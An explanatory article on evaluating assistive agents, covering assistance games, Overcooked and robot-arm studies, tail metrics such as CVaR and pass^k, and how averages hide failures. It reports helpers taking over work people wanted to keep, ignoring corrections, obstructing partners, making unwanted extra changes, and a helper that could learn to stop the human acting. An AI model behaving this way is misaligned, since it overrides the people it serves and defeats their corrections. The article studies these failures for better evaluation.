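# Failures of assistive agents that average scores hide and episode inspection reveals

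## Assistive agents, how they are scored, and four ways they fail

An assistive agent is a robot or program that acts alongside a person to help with a goal that only the person knows. Examples include a robot arm that helps someone reach for a cup, a computer-controlled partner in a cooking game, and a program that edits files at a user's request. Researchers usually test an agent over many episodes, each a complete run of a task, and report the average points or time, or the share of tasks completed. Some agents with good averages still take over work the person wanted to do, act on the wrong goal, carry on after a correction, or get in the person's way.

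In a laboratory trial reported in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), ten people used joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block or a cup and grasp it. In one mode, the software added its own motion from the start, before it was clear which object the person wanted. In the other, it waited to help until it could predict the target with fair confidence. A plot of one participant's grasp in the first mode shows that the participant and the software at times pushed in opposite directions, and they would have clashed even if the software had predicted the right object. The arm still picked up the object, and did so faster than in the second mode, so the trial was a success on completion time. But the participant preferred the slower mode, and one of the ten complained of "feeling it has a mind of its own".

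### The assistance game

The standard formal description of this situation is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game in which two players, a human H and a robot R, act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and parameters θ (theta) that represent what the person wants. The game starts with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Both players know the distribution, but only the human sees θ. At each timestep, both players act, the world changes, and both receive the reward.

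In the assistance game, the robot's reward is always the human's actual reward, so the robot does better as its estimate of θ improves. Sharing the human's reward is different from copying it. A robot that sees someone go to the coffee machine every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to get coffee for itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example with office supplies. A number θ between 0 and 1 sets how much the person cares about paperclips relative to staples, and a batch of *p* paperclips and *q* staples is worth θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. If θ is 0.9, those batches are worth 81, 9 and 50, respectively.

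The step-by-step record of an episode, with every state and every action by both players, is its trajectory. The total reward collected along the way is the return. Each player follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action: the human's policy π<sub>H</sub> can use θ, while the helper's policy π<sub>R</sub> can use only what has happened so far. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the expected return of the pair as

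$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where *s<sub>t</sub>* is the state at timestep *t*, the two *a* terms are the players' actions, and *T* is the last timestep. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less; at γ = 1 the sum is the plain total. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over starting states, over goals, and over chance in the world and in both players' choices. In practice an evaluator runs a large number of episodes, adds up the reward in each, and takes the mean.

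Theorists still use this framework. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the players take turns, and the human, who knows the same starting odds as the robot, can work out what the robot's estimate of θ should be at any point. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) repeats the game with a fresh θ in each round. Its measure, regret, is again a single total for a long run of play: how far the pair's accumulated reward falls short of a set fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned in hindsight.

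### What evaluators measure instead

The formula requires θ, which nobody has written down for a real person. If an evaluator in the office-supplies example only counts items, the mixed batch scores highest at 100 and the other two tie at 90, even though one of those two is worth nine times as much to this person as the other.

In a simulation the experimenter chooses θ, which removes the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues built a house-building task in the video game Minecraft where θ is the complete plan of a house, one of more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans. Correctly placing or breaking a block earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses one. Over 1,000 episodes they recorded how much of the house the pair finished, how many building actions the human side needed, and how much of the house the helper built. Their simulated builder finished 70.8% of the house with 200 actions when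 working alone. With their best helper, the pair finished about 80% with 158 builder actions, and the helper built about 27% of the house. When the builder had to break a block that the helper had misplaced, this was counted like any other building action.

Researchers can also assign a real person a goal, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they gave each of 16 participants a house to copy. The goal specifies what the house should look like, but not which parts the participant would have liked to build or in what order.

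Most evaluations therefore measure what is easy to count. Studies of robot arms record whether the user got the object, how long it took and how much the user moved the joystick. Studies of games record the score, often with a simulated person, a program that stands in for the helped person during training or testing. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen of a cooking game, then trained models to predict what a player would do next. They split the recordings in half and built a simulated person from each half, one available for training the agent and the other for testing it.

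Such stand-ins are cheap, but they are limited substitutes for people. Some of those models got stuck, walking into each other over and over, until the researchers added a rule that made a stuck player take a random action. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) later compared the models with the human recordings by how much of the cooking and delivering each player did, and found that the models covered only part of the human range. A simulated person also can't describe afterwards what its partner was like.

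Tests with real people also use questionnaires. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had 73 people play with each of six helpers, reported the average return, and asked the players about adaptability, frustration and interference. This is better than a score alone, but a rating of a whole game cannot show which moment annoyed the player. Yu and colleagues went further and treated human feedback as the fundamental measure, because a person with their own preferences may want something other than points.

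### The rules of Overcooked

The cooking game in these studies is Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that use it to study how well an agent works with a partner it has never met. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps while the soup cooks, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup served earns 20 points for both players. At every timestep, a player moves up, down, left or right, does nothing, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. Carroll and colleagues scored episodes of 400 timesteps.

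Only served soups count towards the score, so a result of 180 means nine soups, whoever made them. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that in kitchens where one cook can reach everything, one player can do the whole job while the other idles, and the pair may score about as well as two cooks who pass each other ingredients. Collisions only delay the players. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) gives the rule that when both players try to enter the same square at once, neither moves.

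The kitchen's layout affects how the cooks need to work together. Cramped Room is so small that they easily bump into each other, and Coordination Ring is a loop in which they have to agree on a direction. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the quick way to move onions is to pass them over a central counter. Asymmetric Advantages suits each cook to a different job.

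Rules also vary between versions, which makes raw scores hard to compare across papers. Yu and colleagues added tomatoes and gave no reward for a soup that mixes them with onions. *OvercookedV2* (2025) can require a player to start the cooking by hand and can take away 20 points for a wrong delivery. Many researchers also give small bonuses during training. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), putting an ingredient in the pot earns 3 points and picking up a finished soup earns 5.

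### Four failures and their near-misses

Each failure below has a sign to look for in the trajectory, and each resembles a behavior that is harmless or even good.

| Failure | What the helper does | Sign | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Does work or makes choices that the person wanted to keep | The person reaches for a step and finds it done, or struggles to get control back | Welcome help: the person has asked for the step to be done, or has stopped doing it |
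| Misread goal | Acts with confidence on a goal the person does not have | Move after move fits another goal, though the person's actions already rule that goal out | Reasonable guess: the person's actions still fit several goals |
| Ignored correction | Continues or repeats a behaviour after the person has objected to it, undone it or stopped it | The same behaviour comes back after the objection | Slow adaptation: the behaviour dies away over the next few opportunities |
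| Obstruction | Stops or delays the person's own movement or work by its position or actions | The person waits, detours or gives up while the helper has room to move and stays put | Unavoidable collision: both head for the same spot at once, and the helper then gives way |

**Takeover** is the hardest of these to judge from outside, because the same act can be right for one person and wrong for another. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path or carry the person, and either might be right depending on the context. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) includes an Overcooked test in which the partner stops playing and the correct response is to take over the partner's tasks.

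People also want help with some parts of a task and not others. In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), one participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. An assistant that booked a time without asking would have done the delegated work correctly but also made a decision the participant had kept. A fast helper can also take over too much. Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of their helpers' moves because players in earlier trials felt uncomfortable when a much faster partner left them little to contribute. Saving people effort does not guarantee that they will welcome the help. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a three-week study of people with spinal cord injury in which full autonomy took less effort than manual control but left them less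 satisfied on average.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) distinguishes an assistant that does the person's work from one that does the wrong work, which is the sign of a **misread goal**. Yu and colleagues describe a kitchen game where onion soup is the quicker way to score, and a helper whose training partners had all cooked onion soup. When paired with a human who preferred tomatoes, the helper kept adding onions to a pot that already held tomatoes, making soup worth no points. Fetching an onion was a reasonable guess at the start of the game, but not after the tomatoes were in the pot.

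Observers can make this judgment more reliably if they have a record of the person's goal. In a feeding experiment with a robot arm, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* had users say aloud which bite of food they wanted before steering towards it, so the researchers could check whether the bite on the fork was the one requested. Under full autonomy, the software chose the bite itself.

An episode counts as **ignored correction** only if the human objected in a way the helper could have detected. In tasks without speech, the objection is usually physical. Laidlaw and colleagues show a helper that builds the walls of a house too high; the human breaks one block, and the helper then removes the other surplus blocks. The helper guessed wrong about the walls but responded well to the correction. If it had put the broken block back, the label would apply. Slow adaptation is harder to separate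 out, since some facts about a partner only emerge over time. Knott and colleagues note that a helper can detect that its partner has left the keyboard only by keeping track of earlier timesteps. Labelers have to decide beforehand how much delay to allow.

**Obstruction** is the easiest failure to see. Players in Yu and colleagues' study named blocking as the most annoying thing about the Coordination Ring kitchen. Two of the helpers tended to pick up a plate and wait beside a full pot, and they would not go around or make room for a person coming the other way. In *CooT* (2025), several players of the same kitchen complained that the agent blocked their way. Helpers can also block people with objects. In the virtual-reality study *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a player tried to move a stone, and the AI companion moved another one into the way. A single bump in a narrow kitchen does not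 count as obstruction if the helper then moves aside. Knott and colleagues use the same criterion to score their test of a helper standing in its partner's path.

All four labels describe behaviour, not motive. A helper might block a doorway because it plans routes poorly. It might also do so because of how it was trained. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that a helper rewarded only for its own actions could learn to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself. An observer would label both episodes as obstruction and would have to investigate further to find the cause.

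One episode can also fit several labels. In the robot-arm trial, the software pushed against the joystick, which looks like takeover of the route. If it kept pushing after the participant resisted, it also ignored a correction. Misreading the object cannot fully explain the clash, which remained when the researchers gave the software the right object. Du and colleagues report a clearer case from a simulated grid where a helper moves heavy blocks for a person whose destination it has to infer. When the helper misread the goal, it sometimes obstructed the person by putting a block on the square they were trying to reach. The simulated person then waited beside the block, and because waiting gave the helper no new evidence about the destination, neither made further progress.

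## How an average score can hide a failure

An episode that ends in a standoff, like the one in Du and colleagues' grid, should score badly, but someone who reads only the average over all episodes may never learn of it. An average can hide a failure in three ways, which need different remedies.

In **dilution**, the bad episode gets a low score, but the evaluator averages it with many good ones. In **omission**, the bad episode doesn't get a low score, because the return has no term for the relevant factor, such as who did the work. In **compensation**, the helper's mistake would have lowered the score, but the person works around it. For example, the participant who steered against the software in the robot-arm trial still got the object, so the attempt counted as a success.

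An average score can hide an agent's fault because the person compensates for it or because the score does not measure it. One way to tell which is to replace the person with a partner who never repairs the agent's mistakes. The score drops only if the person had been compensating.

| Mechanism | Does the bad episode score low? | Do per-goal scores or worst scores reveal it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
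| Dilution | Yes | Yes, if the sample contains the failure | More episodes, or a search for failures |
| Omission | No | No | Measuring the missing quantity, or looking at the episodes |
| Compensation | No, because the person repaired the damage | No, as long as the repairs succeed | Measuring the person's effort, or looking at the episodes |

### Dilution and the per-goal breakdown

Suppose an evaluator tests three helpers on ten goals, with ten episodes per goal. Helper A scores 60 every time. Helper B scores 70 on nine of the goals and −30 on the tenth, which it always misreads. Its average is (9 × 70 − 30) / 10, which is also 60. Helper C scores 70 in nine episodes of every goal and −30 in the other one, so it averages 60 too.

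| | Helper A | Helper B | Helper C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all episodes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Average on the worst goal | 60 | −30 | 60 |
| Average of the worst 10% of episodes | 60 | −30 | −30 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Average of the middle 50% of episodes | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Breaking scores down by goal reveals the failure of helper B but not that of helper C, whose bad episodes are averaged with its other episodes for each goal. Evaluators can also split scores by kitchen layout, partner, or anything else they know before the episode starts, but a failure stands out only if the split is related to its cause.

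An agent's average score can hide poor results on some kinds of task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim for a simulated user. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, but completed only 50% of its attempts at booking tasks, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. The older Claude Opus 4.6 completed 69% of its attempts at retail tasks and 8% at car insurance tasks.

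### Averaging only the worst episodes

The third row of the table is a tail measure called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The evaluator picks a fraction α, sorts the episodes by return, and averages the worst α of them. With 100 episodes and α = 0.1, this is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.1}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}G_{(i)}$$

where *G*<sub>(1)</sub> is the lowest return, *G*<sub>(2)</sub> the next lowest, and so on. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) proposed the measure for repeated episodes of a finished agent, and noted that the algorithms with the best median score are not always the most reliable.

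*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) examines the worst episodes of algorithms meant to keep the average cost of safety violations below 25 per episode. On one simulated navigation task, an algorithm called CPO met the limit with an average cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. CPO also barely did the task. Its return, which measures task performance, was 2.9, compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms. The paper reports the tail and the return together because an agent can avoid violations by giving up on the task. An assistive agent could likewise avoid some bad episodes by no longer helping.

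CVaR also dilutes rare failures if α is too large. Suppose a helper scores −30 in 1 episode out of 200 and 70 in the rest, for an average of 69.5. At α = 0.1, CVaR averages the worst 10% of episodes, which are the one failure and 19 good episodes. The result is 65, which looks harmless. At α = 0.01, it is 20. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* that when episodes below the maximum return are rarer than α, CVaR moves exactly with the mean. In this example, CVaR at α = 0.1 equals 70 − (70 − 69.5)/0.1, so it adds no information beyond the average and the maximum.

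This lets evaluators pick whichever α makes a helper look good. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying agents in companies, recommends that evaluators fix the tail level and the tolerable risk before they see the results. If the sample contains too few bad episodes for a precise estimate, they should report insufficient evidence and not change the threshold.

### Error bars describe the average

Reinforcement-learning researchers have spent years improving how they report scores, mostly to tell whether one training method really beats another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that scores from 3 to 10 training runs, the typical number in published comparisons, varied enough to rank algorithms in the wrong order. They recommended confidence intervals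 and curves that show what fraction of runs scored above each level.

They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This makes comparisons between training methods more stable because a few extreme scores can't dominate the result. But it is a poor choice for finding failures. In the last row of the helper table, it discards every −30 and ranks helpers B and C above A. The curves would show those episodes, but only if each episode is a separate data point. In the Atari experiment, each score was already an average over 100 episodes.

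In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) point out that a confidence interval for the mean shrinks as runs accumulate, however much the runs differ. The standard deviation does not shrink this way, but it can still mislead. In a pendulum swing-up task, 30% of their training runs failed, and a band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include them. Helper B's band, from 30 to 90, also misses its failures. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which for helper B is −30 to 70. That range would still miss a failure that occurs in 1 of 200 episodes.

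### Failures too rare to appear in the test

A breakdown or tail measure can reveal only failures that happened during testing. If a helper fails in 1 of 200 episodes, the chance that 100 test episodes contain no failure is (1 − 1/200)<sup>100</sup>, or about 61%.

A clean record does put a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent episodes without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

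$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be 3%, six times the rate in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 200 takes about 600 clean episodes. If the evaluator spreads 100 episodes evenly over ten goals, the failure rate on any one goal could be as high as 26% even if all ten of its episodes are clean.

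The bound also assumes that the test episodes are independent and resemble real use. Ten episodes with one person are weaker evidence than one episode each with ten people. The Minecraft house-building study had 16 participants, and a problem that none of 16 people runs into could still affect one person in six. Knott and colleagues first tried to test the robustness of their Overcooked agents with human partners, but found that people played so differently from one another that only a huge sample would have given a clear signal. They add that a helper with enough users will eventually meet situations that no reasonably sized user study contains.

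Evaluators can instead search for failures, as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random test episodes, more than its training had used, would have had a more than 5% chance of missing the problem. They trained a neural network on the falls of earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, to predict how likely a fall was from a given starting pose. They then drew a batch of poses, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell, which took a median of 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, the search took 5 episodes instead of about 1,000.

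The search picks difficult cases, so the share of failures it finds is not the failure rate in normal use. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each test episode according to how much the search had favoured its starting conditions. The approach depends on the finished agent failing in similar ways to its weaker versions. Bourigault and colleagues describe a newer method for simulators that can restart from any chosen state. It concentrates testing on the steps that most affect the worst outcomes. In a small grid world with a cliff, this cut the mean squared error of the CVaR estimate by 76% compared with running complete episodes for the same number of steps.

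Searching for failures is harder when the test includes a person. Knott and colleagues note that an adversary with full control of the partner in Overcooked could make the partner stand in front of the serving area, so that nobody scores. The score would be zero with any helper, so an evaluator would learn nothing about the one under test. A useful search must be limited to actions a real partner might take.

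### Success on every repeated run

Someone who gives a helper the same task every morning cares whether the helper succeeds every time. Let ρ<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that the helper succeeds at task *i* on a single attempt. The average success rate is the mean of ρ<sub>*i*</sub> over the tasks. The chance that *k* independent attempts at task *i* all succeed is ρ<sub>*i*</sub><sup>*k*</sup>, and researchers call the mean of this chance over the tasks pass^k. A different metric, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* attempts succeeds.

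Two helpers can have the same average success rate of 50% but differ in how consistently they succeed. Pass^20 shows the difference because it measures the chance that a helper succeeds at a task in all 20 attempts, averaged over tasks. It is 50% for a helper that always succeeds at half of the tasks and never at the others, but about one in a million for a helper that has an even chance of success on every attempt at every task.

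To estimate pass^k, the evaluator runs each of *M* tasks *n* times and counts the successes *c<sub>i</sub>*:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, the evaluator has to calculate this fraction for each task and then average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power *k* generally gives a different number, sometimes a very different one.

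Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 office tasks 20 times per model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks, and Kimi-K3 on only 68. (If every attempt had an independent 58.3% chance of success, GPT-6 Astra would be expected to pass all 20 runs on 0.002% of tasks, instead of 46%.) GPT-6 Astra also failed all 20 runs on 147 tasks, compared with 31 for Kimi-K3. A regular user of GPT-6 Astra could therefore learn which tasks to hand over, while a user of Kimi-K3 would need to check the result almost every time.

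The published pass^20 figures for the two models, 46.9% and 17.6%, are a little higher than these counts imply because Li and colleagues raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes out of 20 therefore contributes 0.36 instead of 0.

Other agents show similar gaps. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent that operates a desktop computer succeeded in at least one of ten runs on about 78% of tasks, but in all ten on about 36%. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), related work often reports only the average success rate, and too often from a single run.

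Consistency alone does not make an agent good. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the observed success rate. An agent that succeeds half of the time scores 0, but an agent that always fails scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds.

### Small groups produce false alarms

Each further split of the episodes leaves fewer in each group and makes it more likely that at least one group will look bad by chance. If an evaluator separately tests ten goals on which the agent has no real problem, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

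The score on the worst goal is especially prone to distortion by chance. Suppose all ten goals have a true average of 60, single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 30, and each goal gets ten episodes. The ten measured averages will have a standard deviation of about 9.5, and the lowest will typically be around 45, which is 15 points below the true average even though no goal is worse than any other.

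Milletarì and Kundu compared a language model before and after extra training on the 507 office tasks, again with 20 runs per task. The average improved in all five business areas, but the measured success rate fell on 126 individual tasks. Some of those drops must be noise, since two batches of 20 runs on a task with a true success rate of 50% can easily differ by 30 percentage points. When Milletarì and Kundu tested each task at the 95% level, they found 164 significant changes, counting both gains and losses. The same tests would have flagged about 25 tasks even if the training had changed nothing, so most of the 164 changes are probably real, but the results don't show which ones.

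A common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. This keeps false alarms rare but misses more real failures, and in small groups it may miss nearly all of them. When episodes are easy to run, it is better to treat the flagged goals as possible failures and run new episodes on those goals alone, because a fluke will usually disappear in the second batch.

Extra episodes on the same goals can't replace extra goals, though. If an evaluator samples *M* tasks and runs each one *N* times, the variance of the overall average is

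$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where τ<sup>2</sup> measures how much the success probability ρ differs between tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu got a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as if they were 400 different tasks gave 0.025, which makes the result look almost three times as precise as it is. Repeated games with the same few people cause the same problem when the evaluator wants to know how a helper will do with everyone else.

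### What the return leaves out

None of these methods helps when the score leaves out something that matters. Suppose that helper D, like helper A, scores 60 in every episode, but does all the cooking even though its partner wanted to cook. The two helpers have identical returns, so every figure calculated from those returns is identical too, including the worst-goal score, CVaR and pass^k. Real Overcooked games have ended with equal scores but very unequal shares of work. Researchers can also leave out failed episodes entirely, as when they average the number of steps over successful trials only.

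Li and colleagues calculated how many of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models would have passed a weak check that required only a tidy ending and at least one action that changed a record. They found that 81% would have passed, which is more than half of all attempts in the sample, including the successful ones. For their full check, they compared the final database with the correct one and found unwanted extra changes in 43% of the failures. Splitting the weak check's results by business area would not have revealed those changes.

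*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring the whole trajectory as well as the final result. This works well for quantities that someone has thought to measure, such as each player's share of the cooking or the time spent waiting in a doorway. Finding the others requires watching some of the episodes.

### What the person repairs

Compensation hides damage that the score would otherwise count, because the person repairs the damage before it affects the score. If a mistake would lower the return by *L* points and the person recovers a fraction *c* of them, the return falls by only (1 − *c*)*L*. When a skilled partner recovers everything, a clumsy helper scores as well as a careful one. The same helper may do much worse with a beginner, so scores from experienced players are a poor guide to how beginners will do.

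The office and desktop studies suggest how large the effect can be. When an attempt failed, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let a simulated user tell the desktop agent what had gone wrong, and allowed up to five retries. With this feedback, the success rate of an agent based on Kimi 2.5 rose from 51% to 73%. When the agent learned only that it had failed, the rate rose to 62%. The simulated user could see the evaluation signals, so it probably knew more about each mistake than a real person would. Still, an evaluator who recorded only the final outcome would credit the agent with 73% and leave out the user's explanations.

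Counting the person's actions, corrections and requests shows some of this work, especially when the counts are compared with a baseline of the same person working alone. The total can still hide repairs. In the Minecraft study, for example, breaking a block that the helper had misplaced counted as ordinary building. To separate repairs from ordinary building, an evaluator would have to check the trajectory to see who had placed each broken block.

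## What formal models say about why helpers fail

A helper can fail because of a bug, but it can also fail while working as designed, by choosing the actions with the highest expected return. Its designers have to specify a reward, a set of possible goals and a model of how people act. If any of these is wrong, the helper can calculate that one of the four failures is the best choice.

### Takeover when only the result counts

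Suppose a task has ten steps that must be done one after another. The person needs 6 seconds for each step and the helper needs 2. Finishing the task earns 100 points, and each second subtracts 1. If the person does everything, the return is 100 − 60 = 40. Each step the helper takes over saves 4 seconds, so the return is highest, at 80, when the helper does all ten.

If the helper and the person can work at the same time, the best plan leaves some work for the person. A helper three times as fast as the person should do about three-quarters of the steps. But the plan gives the person a share only because this saves time, and the reward is the same whichever steps they get. The reward in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft study also gives the same point for a correct block whoever places it.

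The answer changes if the reward includes a value *v<sub>i</sub>* that the person puts on doing step *i* themselves. If each second costs *c* points, and the step takes the person *t<sub>i</sub><sup>H</sup>* seconds and the helper *t<sub>i</sub><sup>R</sup>*, the helper should leave the step alone when

$$v_i > c\,(t_i^H - t_i^R)$$

Say the task is baking a cake, and the person values icing it at 10 points. Leaving the icing to the person adds those 10 points but loses 4 for the extra time, so the best return rises from 80 to 86.

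The helper usually has to estimate *v<sub>i</sub>*, and then a good average can again hide a failure. If 30% of people value doing the icing themselves at 10 points and the rest don't care, the average value is 3, which is less than the 4 points saved. A helper that can't tell these people apart gets the highest possible average return by icing every cake, even though it takes over from the 30% who wanted to do it. Seeing someone reach for the icing bag would help, but only if the model contains *v<sub>i</sub>*. Without that term, the helper can only interpret the reach as a mistake or as a clue about how the cake should look.

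Some models even count the person's involvement as a cost. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies people who push on a robot arm to correct its motion. Its model assumes that people want to push as little as possible and let the robot do the task by itself. This assumption is plausible for someone correcting a robot that carries a cup, but it would be a poor model of someone who wants to keep doing part of the task.

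Researchers have proposed several terms to protect the person's role. One, in the *Proceedings of the Workshop on Social Robots in Therapy* (2018), is for a robot that helps someone sort medication into a grid:

$$\text{autonomy}=\frac{c-|\text{need}-\text{assistance}|}{c}$$

The constant *c* sets the scale. With *c* = 10 and a need of 4, assistance of 4 gives a score of 1, and assistance of 10 gives 0.4. Too little help also lowers the score. *Human Autonomy as a Design Principle for Socially Assistive Robots* (2022) describes a robot that applies the same idea by choosing among four levels of help, from spoken encouragement to gestures. But the help people need may differ from the help they want. For example, someone who can sort their own pills may be tired and want the robot to do it.

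*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) proposes a penalty for any action likely to reduce the person's future ability to choose and pursue goals. Du and colleagues have the helper maximise empowerment, a measure of how much the person can control what happens next, instead of inferring goals. Protecting the person's role may not reduce performance much. In a study with 24 participants, *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* found that more robot automation improved performance but weakened people's feeling of being in control, and that performance could be nearly optimal without people losing that feeling.

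### Inferring a goal from actions

A helper that cannot observe the goal has to work it out from what the person does. Most models assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose good actions but sometimes slip. The probability that a person with goal θ takes action *a* in state *s* is

$$P(a\mid s,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}$$

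where *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ) is the return that the person can expect after taking the action. The parameter β sets how reliably people choose well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and at a very large β the person almost always takes the best one.

The helper starts with a probability *b*(θ) for each goal on its list. After each action it applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each probability by the likelihood of the action under that goal and rescales the results to add up to 1:

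$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\frac{P(a\mid s,\theta)\,b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a\mid s,\theta')\,b(\theta')}$$

Rescaling can make a helper confident in the wrong goal when the true goal is not on the list. Suppose someone steers a robot arm towards a pepper mill, but the list contains only a cup and a plate, with equal starting probabilities. The cup is slightly closer to the route, so each movement has a probability of 0.02 if the goal is the cup and 0.01 if it is the plate. After five movements, the odds in favour of the cup are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 to 1, so the helper gives it a probability of 32/33, or about 97%.

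Both goals on the helper's list explain the movements badly. If each movement has a probability of 0.5 under A, the pepper mill, then all five together are almost ten million times more likely under A than under the cup. But Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list, so more evidence makes the helper more confident in the wrong one. If A had been on the list with a starting probability of 0.1%, the helper would have been about 97% sure of A after three movements.

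Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, showed this effect with a simulated robot arm that knew two goals. When they steered it along the best path to a third goal, the probability of one of the known goals quickly went to 1. Under a rule that gives the robot more control as this probability rises, the user would have had no control left.

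### Detecting that the true goal is missing

Bobu and colleagues address this by inferring β along with the goal. If a listed goal explains the person's actions well, the most likely β for that goal is high. If the actions look almost random under every listed goal, β is low for all of them, which suggests that the list is incomplete.

In a test of this, 12 people guided a real robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list of things people might care about included efficient motion, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in every objective.

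The method failed when a listed objective happened to fit the person's action. From a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as the list gets richer, because some objective on a rich list will fit almost any single action. The robot then needs more varied evidence before it can tell that no single objective explains all of the person's actions.

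How quickly a helper learns also matters, since it may do damage before its confidence drops. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) calculates how quickly a robot can learn that a person is not heading for a door, which depends on where the person starts. Someone in the open space near the door can walk away from it, so the robot can learn this quickly.

Zurek and colleagues used low confidence to hand control back to the user. For each known goal, they estimated

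$$\hat\beta=\frac{tk}{2\times\text{extra cost}}$$

where *t* is the number of timesteps so far, *k* is the number of dimensions in which the user can act, and the extra cost is how much worse the user's path is than the best path to that goal. (They also used a version with an added constant.) The user's share of control is 1/β̂, up to a maximum of 1. With *t* = 10 and *k* = 3, an extra cost of 3 gives β̂ = 5 and leaves the user with 20% of the control. An extra cost of 30 gives β̂ = 0.5 and leaves the user with all of it.

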